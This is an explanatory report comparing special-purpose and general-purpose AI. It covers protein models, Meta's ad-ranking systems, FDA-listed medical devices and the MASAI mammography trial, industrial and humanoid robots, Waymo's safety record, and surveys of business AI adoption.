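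In August 2026, news came that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already taking the work forward. A narrow system can be finished in a way that a general assistant can't, because its developers can define success in advance. Once finished, it can stay in use for years at little cost. Prices of general models may keep falling, but a prediction already in a free database costs a researcher almost nothing.

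Later systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict both a protein's shape and how it binds to other molecules, including possible drugs. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company in Google's parent group, reported in February 2026 that its system IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of binding predictions. The company ran this comparison itself, and accurate binding predictions don't guarantee a working drug. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding in November, its first drug candidates were still on their way to clinical trials.

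IsoDDE combines several models that simulate molecules, and the company uses it together with AI agents that reason about biological systems. The agents have not replaced the simulation models. As at ECMWF, the more general component selects what to calculate, and specialised models do the calculation.

Biohub (2026), a research organisation, took a different approach, using methods from language models. It trained a model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, treating amino acids much as a chatbot treats words. A second model, ESMFold2, predicts protein structures. Biohub expects a model trained on sequences from across all of life to learn general rules about how proteins fold, interact and function. ESMC is therefore broader than a model that only predicts structures, but it was trained on proteins and can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

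### Recommendation and advertising

When someone opens Instagram or Facebook, software has a fraction of a second to choose from a huge number of ads. Running a large model on all of them would take too long, so Meta, which owns both services, splits the work into two stages. A system called Andromeda first picks a manageable set of candidates. Other models then rank these more carefully, drawing on a very large model called GEM, as Search Engine Land explains. Platforms that recommend videos or products commonly use the same two stages.

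A ranking model estimates the chance that the user will click on each candidate ad or make a purchase. In a simplified auction, the platform multiplies this chance by what the advertiser will pay and shows the ad with the highest result. Suppose one advertiser offers $20 per sale and the user has a 0.2% chance of buying, while another offers $5 and the chance is 1%. The first ad is worth 4 cents on average and the second 5 cents, so the platform shows the second. If the model had overestimated the first chance at 0.3%, it would have valued that ad at 6 cents, and the platform would have shown it instead. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore cost a platform money, and platforms make many such choices every day.

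This calculation doesn't require a system to resemble a person. People can't reliably estimate such small probabilities and have no experience of reading billions of click histories. The model also has a narrow objective, which is to predict what users will do, whether or not the purchase is good for them.

Meta once used hundreds of ranking models, each trained and run separately for a particular place or purpose. Meta (2023) described replacing them with Lattice, a shared system with trillions of parameters that learned from thousands of kinds of data. One reason was the cost of maintaining so many models. Another was positive transfer between tasks, meaning that behaviour in one place can help to predict behaviour in another. For example, someone who watches running videos on Instagram may be more likely to click on a shoe ad on Facebook.

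Meta (2025) then introduced GEM, a large model that passes on what it learns to the company's other ad models. ByteByteGo's *How Meta Built a New AI-Powered Ads Model for 5% Better Conversions* explains that GEM needs too much computing power to choose ads directly, so smaller models serve users. According to a summary by the software company ZenML (2025), there are hundreds of these models, and Meta's methods of transferring knowledge to them were twice as effective as standard distillation.

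Meta therefore still has hundreds of specialised models, but they now share much of their knowledge. This follows the pattern of many products derived from a few models, except that here the original model is itself a special-purpose system and belongs to Meta.

Meta (2026) reported in August that it trains GEM on several thousand graphics chips and had quadrupled the computation used for training within 12 months. That scale is comparable to the training of large language models, although GEM only deals with ads. Meta's engineers also found that hardware and software designed for language models didn't suit GEM well, because its data and design are different. Specialised systems can become very large when each small improvement is worth a lot of money.

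Large models are a problem when a user is waiting for a page to load. In a post from March, Meta (2026) describes the difficulty of making its live ranking models as large and complex as language models while keeping them fast and affordable. Meta (2026) explains in another August post that a later design does most of the work in advance. A large model processes each user's history offline, and a much lighter one uses the results when ranking ads. The engineers could plan this because they knew exactly which question the system would answer. A chatbot's answers are harder to prepare in advance because users could ask about anything.

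Meta credits the newer design and other improvements with raising conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5%. Reports from 2025 credited GEM with increases of 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count the same gains twice. They also come from Meta, which sells the ads, and they measure progress against its own earlier systems. They therefore show that larger shared models can outperform smaller separate ones in advertising, but not how a general language model with the same information would perform. Such a model would have to be accurate and fast enough to compare many ads before the page appears.

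### Authorised medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI medical devices authorised for sale in the United States. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The FDA authorised 6 such devices in 2015 and 295 in 2025. The 295 came from 221 manufacturers, so this market has far more suppliers than the market for leading general models.

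Most of the devices read medical images. RT Medical, another software company, reports that 1,164 of the 1,524 devices on the list at the end of March 2026, or 76%, were in radiology. The share was the same at the end of 2025. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Radiology suits this kind of software because hospitals store scans in standard digital formats and can often check a reading against a later diagnosis. Much other medical work involves talking to patients or examining them, which leaves fewer records that software can easily learn from.

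The list is an imperfect count of products. The FDA finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. A company may need a new authorisation when it changes a product significantly, so one product can have several entries. The list also does not show which devices share an underlying model.

It is even weaker evidence of use. Authorisation lets a company sell a device, but hospitals might not buy it, and doctors might ignore one that their hospital has bought. Authorisation doesn't prove that patients benefit, either. An audit of 691 devices, summarised by IntuitionLabs, found incomplete reporting of how manufacturers had tested them, including whether there had been a randomised trial and what had happened to patients.

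One device tested in such a trial is Transpara, which reads mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which took place within Sweden's national breast screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

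The software reduced the amount of reading by 44%, although a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. If about a tenth of the women have a score of 10, each mammogram needs an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

The main question was whether the saving led to more missed cancers, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and they found that it was not.

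Several headlines went further and announced a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. With such small numbers, the true effect could, by a rough calculation, be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The reported 27% reduction in interval cancers of more aggressive types is based on even fewer cases.

There is stronger evidence that the software helped radiologists find cancers at the screening itself. Screening caught 73.8% of cancers in the control group and about 80% in the group with the software, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, epocrates reports, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. In an earlier analysis of the trial, screening with the software had found 29% more cancers, according to Femtech Insider. Finding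 more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

The trial is much better evidence of usefulness than an entry on the FDA's list. But it only compared radiologists using one product with radiologists working without it. It did not test a general model, or software making decisions by itself. The saving would also be different in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because there would be no second reading to remove.

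### How regulation keeps medical AI narrow

American device rules encourage narrow products, whatever the underlying model can do. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* analysed an earlier list of 1,247 AI devices and found that 96% had come through a route called 510(k) clearance. A manufacturer using this route states what the device is for and shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker of a program that looks for cancer in mammograms can cite earlier programs with the same purpose, but a general model that answers any medical question has no obvious predecessor and no short list of purposes.

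Part of the variety on the FDA's list may come from the way the rules divide up products. A company with one network that can find ten conditions on scans may still have to collect evidence for each use, and may seek clearance for each one separately. The list could then show ten narrow devices where an engineer would see one broader model. MedTech Dive notes that regulators are under pressure to adapt because developers increasingly want to use generative AI and multipurpose models. Guidance from August 2025 allows manufacturers to agree planned changes to a device with the FDA in advance. This makes updates easier, but doesn't permit a manufacturer to turn a mammogram reader into a general medical assistant.

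The rules also reflect how much testing a broad system needs. The MASAI researchers could judge Transpara mainly by one outcome, interval cancers, but they still needed more than 100,000 women and about two years of follow-up. A system with fifty medical uses might need a separate test for many of them. Even without a regulator, a careful hospital would want that evidence, and it would be cheaper to obtain for a narrow device.

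Regulation leaves room for general-purpose AI in medicine. Doctors already put difficult cases to general chatbots, as the comparisons with OpenEvidence showed, and the device rules mainly govern what companies may market for purposes such as diagnosis. In weather forecasting and advertising, organisations can broaden a system whenever they think it will work better. ECMWF added waves and snow to its weather model, and Meta merged hundreds of ad models, without having to show a regulator that each new use was safe. Their systems remain specialised for other reasons, such as the data they learn from and how quickly they must produce results.

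## Robots and driverless vehicles

A robot's resemblance to a person depends partly on its body, which the buyer has to pay for. Legs need motors and constant balancing, and a hand with five jointed fingers costs more than a pincer. A firm that cares only about function should buy these parts only for jobs that need them. The table compares four kinds of machine.

| Machine | Usual task | Body | Main sensors | Control method | Number |
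|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Welding, assembling or moving parts | Usually a jointed arm, fixed in place | Joint sensors, sometimes cameras | Mostly programmed movements | 5 million in use in 2025 |
| Transport and logistics robot | Carrying goods around a building | Usually a wheeled platform | Laser scanners, cameras or floor markers | Route planning, often from a central computer | 117,500 sold in 2025 |
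| Waymo taxi | Carrying passengers | A car | Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Learned models that perceive, predict and plan | About 4,000 in October 2026 |
| Humanoid | Mostly shows, research and collecting data | Two arms, with legs or wheels | Cameras, joint and force sensors | Learned movements, often with a remote operator | Over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 |

### Factory and warehouse robots

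Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the number in use rose by 9% to 5 million, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. That total has more than doubled in seven years. There are now 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and 1,066 in South Korea, according to the federation's *Press Releases*.

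China installed 354,000 of the new robots, 59% of the world total. Electronics companies there installed 96,400, the car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, the food industry increased its installations by 30% to about 3,000, about as many as the electronics industry and the metal and machinery industry each installed, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*.

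A traditional factory arm follows a path that a technician has programmed. Sensors in its joints measure the arm's position, and the controller corrects any difference from the planned one. If every car door arrives in the same place, the arm doesn't need a camera to find it. Many of the 5 million robots therefore use little or no AI. They are good evidence that manufacturers will buy machines that look nothing like people, but much weaker evidence about special-purpose AI.

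An arm is also less specialised than it looks, because the same model can do different jobs with a different program and a different tool at its end. Rodney Brooks, who co-created the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, describes these tools in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of a simple gripper with two parallel fingers. Other arms pick things up with suction cups, and delivery companies have adopted soft packages partly because suction cups grip them well.

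Warehouses have divided up jobs in a similar way. A wheeled robot can carry a shelf to a worker, who picks out the right item by hand. Carrying is easy to automate, and the robot needs no fingers to do it. In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot. Suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, nearly half of all professional service robots sold, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Hospitality and floor-cleaning robots came next. These figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household tasks.

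### How a driverless taxi works

The developers of driverless taxis add sensors and computers to a car. No company runs a taxi service with humanoid robots in the driver's seat, even though roads, like buildings, were made for people.

A typical driverless taxi has cameras that read signs and traffic lights, radar that measures how fast things are moving, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to an object 30 metres away and back. The software compares these measurements with a detailed map to work out the car's position. It then lists the surrounding vehicles, people and obstacles, with the position and speed of each.

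Next, the software predicts what each of them might do. A cyclist approaching a parked van will probably move out to pass it, but might stop. The planner compares several paths and chooses one that keeps the risk of a collision low, obeys the traffic rules and makes reasonable progress. A controller turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the car can change its plan if the cyclist stops. Some developers train one large network to do several of these steps together.

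A driverless car senses in every direction at once and measures distances that a human driver, with two forward-facing eyes, has to estimate. But a human driver has a lifetime of knowledge about other people, such as what a wave from another driver means. Drexler thought a driving system should get this kind of knowledge from a separate model of human behaviour.

Driverless cars also learn differently from human drivers, because a fleet can pool its experience. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need more than 3,800 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet will encounter an event that happens once in 10 million miles about five times a quarter, while most people will never see it. Engineers can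 add recordings of such events to the training data and send the improved software to every car. The cars don't learn from one another automatically, because people have to choose the data and test the new version. Any flaw in the new version also reaches every car.

Waymo's service was open in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data described in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, but these empty miles make total mileage a poor measure of the cars' useful work.

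Waymo's fleet is still small, with roughly 4,000 cars in October, though the company reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars also need some human help. Brooks points out that people monitor driverless taxis remotely and occasionally send them instructions.

### Whether driverless taxis are safer

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covered the 56.7 million miles the cars drove up to January 2025. The baseline was the crash rate of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar roads and in the same places.

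Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower (margin of error 87% to 99%). Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

Waymo stands to gain from this result, although it used crash reports that the law requires it to send to the federal government. The human baseline is less certain than Waymo's record, because people don't report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. The baseline also includes drunk and tired drivers, so the study doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than a careful taxi driver. The study also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because 56.7 million miles is too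 short a distance. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one over that distance. Waymo now drives almost as far every quarter, which should make later comparisons more precise, but its new cities may have different weather and traffic.

If the result holds, a system that senses and learns unlike a person can do a difficult human job more safely than the average person. But the result compares a special-purpose system with people, so it doesn't show how well a general-purpose model would drive with the same sensors.

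### How many humanoids companies sell, and to whom

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, including only those over 140 cm tall and intended for professional use. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped around 13,000 humanoids that year, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026).

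Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that makers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100 for the same period. In both counts, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped most of the robots. American makers were far behind in 2025. Figure, Agility Robotics and Apptronik each shipped only tens of units that year, and Tesla was still testing its robot internally, according to figures from research firm IDC in IT Brief Australia.

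The sources disagree more about what the robots are for. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for over 70% of shipments. Counterpoint Research gives a more detailed breakdown:

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performances, research and producing training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance, including in shops | About 19% | 4,200 |
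| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

The two breakdowns may be compatible if TechNode's source counts a robot rented out for a show as commercial. Counterpoint's is more useful here because it separates factory work from other uses. Counterpoint counted about 4,000 humanoids going to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories alone were installing about 300,000 conventional robots every six months. In entertainment, customers may be paying for the human form itself, as they are with AI companions. A humanoid bought to produce training data is helping to develop other humanoids, so its sale doesn't show that humanoids are already useful for much else.

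These counts show that businesses overwhelmingly use non-humanoid robots today, but they don't prove that businesses will prefer them in the long run. Conventional robot arms have had about sixty years to improve, while humanoids have been on sale in large numbers for only a year or two. A similar count in the early years of industrial robots would have found very few arms.

The forecasts also leave it unclear whether humanoids will soon outnumber industrial robots in annual sales. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number tripled every year, it would reach 1.35 million in 2029, more than the 806,000 industrial robots that the federation expects factories to install that year. But TechNode gives a projection of only 500,000 a year by 2030. Growth rates from such a small base are a poor guide to future sales, especially when many buyers are researchers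 and entertainers, whose demand may soon be met.

### The case for a human body

Developers of humanoid robots argue that stairs, door handles, shelves and tools suit the human body, so a robot with a similar body could take over a job without changes to the building. Such a robot would be the physical version of plug-and-play automation, and the idea appeals to employers for the same reason.

They also expect one body to do many jobs. Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, who contrasts millions of kinds of special-purpose robot with "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". A factory making a million identical robots can spread its design costs over all of them, much as Barnett's general model spreads its training cost over many tasks. A warehouse could also move its humanoids from unloading lorries to packing boxes as demand changed, while a conveyor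 belt would stand idle.

A third argument for humanoid robots is that a robot with two arms and two hands can, in principle, be trained to copy the movements of people in ordinary videos. Figure plans to train its robots this way. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks such as folding T-shirts. Other kinds of robot data are expensive. According to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* (Paxton, 2025), the company Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of it to train its first model. Language models had far more data to learn from, in the form of text.

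All three arguments depend on the robots becoming good enough to do varied work. Most humanoids in use still have specialised jobs and often need a person to control them remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics. A robot can also offer some of the benefits without copying the whole human body. Wheels work well in a warehouse with a flat floor, and a robot can have two arms without legs.

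### Brooks's objections and the replies

Brooks has built humanoids himself. His company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of its Baxter and Sawyer robots for factory work. They were safe enough to work beside people, but the company struggled. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, industry observers say this was because the safety mechanisms made the robots imprecise, while Brooks says the design was too unfamiliar to buyers. He now helps run a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument.

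In a 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids, even with minimal dexterity, was more than ten years away. His main objection concerns touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a person took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match.

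Supporters of learning from video reply that neural networks have learned to handle speech, images and language well from large amounts of data. Brooks answers that engineers first had to put each kind of data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. If a video doesn't show how hard a person is gripping a glass, more videos like it may not provide that information.

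Brooks's other main objection is that walking humanoids are dangerous. They use powerful motors to stay upright, and if one falls anyway, its fast-moving metal legs can hit people nearby. Energy rises steeply with size, so a full-size humanoid can be dangerous even if a small one may seem safe. Doubling a robot's size in every direction increases its mass eightfold, so its limbs carry eight times as much energy at the same speed. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because that energy depends on mass multiplied by height. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

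Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, accepts many of the difficulties Brooks describes but disagrees with his conclusion. He points out that developers know about the missing touch data. Figure's latest robot at the time had touch sensors in its hands, and the home robot NEO, from the company 1X, could estimate forces from the pull on its artificial tendons. Cameras on a robot's hands can also show when an object slips or bends. As for safety, NEO weighs only 66 pounds (30 kg), has a soft covering and can't move as violently as some other humanoids. Paxton considers safety a stronger objection than touch, but expects developers to overcome it.

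1X opened pre-orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025 at $20,000. In a journalist's video from around that time, NEO took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, and a person controlled it remotely for many of its demonstrations. Paxton expects owners or remote operators to teach each robot the tasks it can't manage in a particular home. If 1X then fine-tunes a separate model for every robot, as he thought likely at first, even a general-purpose body would need a specialised controller.

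Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told an interviewer that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. A humanoid that only carries boxes between several machines might still be worth buying. But a wheeled robot with an arm might carry them more cheaply, so his argument makes a humanlike body harder to justify.

A commenter on Brooks's essay, who appears to work for Agility, answers concerns about safety by noting that factories already keep conventional robots physically separate from people, and that humanoids can start out the same way. This answer has the same problem. Brooks had argued that humanoids are supposed to work in the same spaces as people, and that a firm with a separate area for robots could build a special-purpose machine for it.

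Humanoids will also have to compete on running costs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists the speed of each work cycle, energy use and maintenance costs among the standards humanoids must meet in factories. Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a robot on legs uses energy just to stay balanced.

By August 2026, Counterpoint Research was reporting groups of AgiBot robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, had raised its 2026 target for one series of industrial humanoids to 5,000 units. This is faster progress than readers of Brooks's essay might have expected. But a company can put robots on a production line without saving money, so these deployments don't yet refute his forecast about profitable use.

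Brooks also predicted that the word "humanoid" would stretch to cover robots with wheels, grippers and any number of arms. There are already signs of this. In January 2026 Galbot, the third-largest maker in Counterpoint's count, launched a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy loads. By IDC's figures, two-legged robots brought in only about two-thirds of humanoid revenue in 2025. If makers keep replacing legs with wheels and hands with grippers, the number of robots counted as humanoid will rise while the robots become less like people.

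### General-purpose control in other bodies

A general-purpose model can control a robot that doesn't have a humanlike body. Physical Intelligence trains such models on many robot tasks, then fine-tunes them for particular jobs. Its best public test used household challenges that Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed for humanoids. The challenges included opening a self-closing door, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out.

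Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company attempted Holson's challenges for humanoid robots using robot arms with simple pincers instead of hands. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the robots completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months, although Holson had expected the challenges to take years.

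The robots weren't reliable, however, succeeding in 52% of attempts on average and getting 72% of the way through a task. Robots that need help on almost half their attempts wouldn't save people much time. But a standard vision and language model that the company fine-tuned without the earlier robot training never succeeded and got only 9% of the way, so the broad training on robot tasks was essential. The company chose its own set-up and ran the test itself, but it didn't choose the tasks.

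Holson picked some tasks because he thought they needed a sense of touch or hands with many fingers. He later admitted he was wrong, since cameras and pincers were enough (*Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*). This weakens Brooks's argument about touch, at least for these tasks, but it also weakens the case for humanlike hands.

The robot's hardware still limited what it could do. It couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow. More training cannot change the gripper's width, but a company that needs shirts turned could fit a slimmer gripper without buying a complete humanoid.

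Robots without human bodies may be able to learn from videos of people too. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published work on how this ability emerges as its models grow. If the ability becomes reliable, humanoids will lose part of their advantage in training data.

The company Physical Intelligence says on its website that it expects general-purpose control models to cause a "Cambrian explosion" of robotics applications, a reference to the period when many new kinds of animal appeared. Makers could then design a cheap body for each job without training its controller from scratch. A warehouse might use carts, arms and sorting machines that look completely different but run on versions of the same model.

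## Surveys of AI use by firms and sectors

Business software is harder to count than robots or taxis, so researchers ask firms what they use. The answers depend heavily on the question and who answers it. Two surveys of American firms from the end of 2025 put AI use at 18% and 78%. Surveys are also better at showing how far AI has spread than what kind it is, because firms usually report what their software does rather than what sort of model it contains.

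### Five technologies in 2017

The best early baseline is the US Annual Business Survey of 2018, which asked about 2017. The Census Bureau and the National Science Foundation sent it to 850,000 firms, and 69% responded. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers about five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. It found that 5.8% of firms used at least one of these to produce goods or services. Use of each ranged from 0.8% of firms for guided vehicles to 2.9% for machine learning.

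The total was 18.2% when weighted by employment. This method counts each firm in proportion to its staff, so the result approximates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. For example, if one firm with 500 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 85% of the workers. The weighted figure for 2017 was higher than the unweighted one because large firms were much more likely to use AI. Most firms with over 5,000 employees used at least some.

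Every sector used AI, but different sectors favoured different kinds. Guided vehicles were about nine times as common in firms serving crop farms as in firms nationwide. Voice recognition was most common in healthcare and legal services, and machine vision in technical and trade schools. Only 1.3% of firms had robots, but 57.5% of those also used at least one of the five AI technologies. These patterns are what one would expect if firms were buying tools for particular jobs, but firms had little alternative in 2017, when nobody sold general-purpose language models.

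The 5.8% figure excludes about a fifth of firms, which either didn't answer the AI questions or didn't know the answers. If none of them used AI, the true figure would be a little under 5%.

### What firms used by early 2026

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69% said their firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Executives could choose more than one technology from a list.

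| Technology | Share of firms using it |
|---|---|
| Generating text with large language models | 41% |
| Processing data with machine learning | About 30% |
| Creating visual content | About 30% |
| Processing images with machine learning | 20% |
| Robotics | 9% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3% |

These shares add up to about 133%, so the average firm that used AI reported roughly two of the listed technologies. Text generation, the typical use of a general-purpose model, was the most common. Many firms also used AI to process data and images, which are typical tasks for special-purpose systems.

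The researchers had asked firms in the United Kingdom the same question in early 2025, and the share using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. Use of every technology on the list increased, including robotics and image processing. So language models spread among British firms without replacing the other technologies overall, although some firms may have moved individual tasks from older software to a chatbot.

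Executives in the four countries expected data processing with machine learning to become the most common use within three years, ahead of text generation. If they are right, firms will use more AI of a kind that is often special-purpose. But firms can also analyse data with a general model, and businesses have sometimes mispredicted their own use of AI. According to TechInformed (2026), American businesses' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. Their later forecasts were more accurate.

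The results in the table are weighted by employment for every country except Australia, so they reflect larger employers more than the typical firm. They also don't show how much firms use each technology. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and over 90% reported that it had not changed how many people their firm employed over the past three years.

### Why two American surveys disagree

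The American part of the executive survey comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. At almost the same time, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI through questions added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of firms in the Census survey used AI.

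| | Census Bureau | Atlanta Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | About 117,000 | About 1,000 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees, as a share of the sample | 2.2% | 27.4% |
| Question | Whether the business used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Which AI technologies on a list the business currently uses |
| Share using AI, each firm counted equally | 18% | Not the survey's measure |
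| Share using AI, weighted by employment | 32% | 78% |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks the mix of large and small firms is probably the main reason for the difference. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census sample includes many of them. The Atlanta Fed's sample has far more large firms because it is designed to represent employment.

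But Census results published a month after Allen's note suggest that firm size explains only a small part of the gap. Weighting the answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, so even a sample made up entirely of such firms would be far below 78%.

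The wording of the question probably matters more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI used in any business function. By Allen's figures, a little under 10% of firms answered yes in September and 18% did at the end of the year. Few firms could have started using AI in those three months, so most of the increase must have come from the new wording.

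A list of technologies may also remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. An executive who doesn't think of the firm's document scanner as AI may still tick "image processing using machine learning". Earlier results fit this explanation. The Annual Business Survey, which named and defined each technology, found that 5.8% of firms used AI in production in 2017. Yotzov and colleagues cite 5% from the Census Bureau's single question in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Weighted by employment, the figures were 18% in 2017 and 9% in 2024. AI use is very unlikely to have halved over those seven years. The earlier survey also covered a whole year, while the later one covered two weeks.

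The surveys' respondents may also differ in their knowledge and motives. About 70% of the Atlanta Fed's respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, who should know more about their firms than most employees do. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. But Allen points out that senior leaders may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

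Low response rates are another problem. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10% for the Census survey, compared with 69% for the 2018 survey. If firms that use AI were twice as likely to respond as other firms, a measured share of 18% would mean a true share of only about 10%. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 31%. Statisticians can correct for differences in size and industry between firms that respond and firms that don't, but they can't tell whether interest in AI affected who responded.

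The executive panels consist of volunteers, so they could have the same problem. Yotzov and colleagues show that sales and employment growth in their American and British panels track official statistics closely. This is good evidence that the firms are economically typical, but it doesn't show that they are typical in their use of AI.

Allen reports survey evidence that about 41% of American workers used generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, in their jobs in November 2025. The share working at firms where somebody used it must be higher still, unless everyone at those firms did. The Census figure of 32% therefore looks too low as a measure of how many people work where AI is in use, even allowing for differences in who the surveys cover. Some of the difference comes from staff who use AI without the firm having decided to adopt it. When the Census Bureau asked separately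 whether workers used AI in their tasks, the share of firms reporting use rose to 23%, or 41% weighted by employment.

Allen recommends the Census survey for estimating the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI. Neither figure is comparable with the 5.8% from 2017, because the survey questions are too different.

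### Narrow use within firms

In the Census survey, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of 15 business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing.

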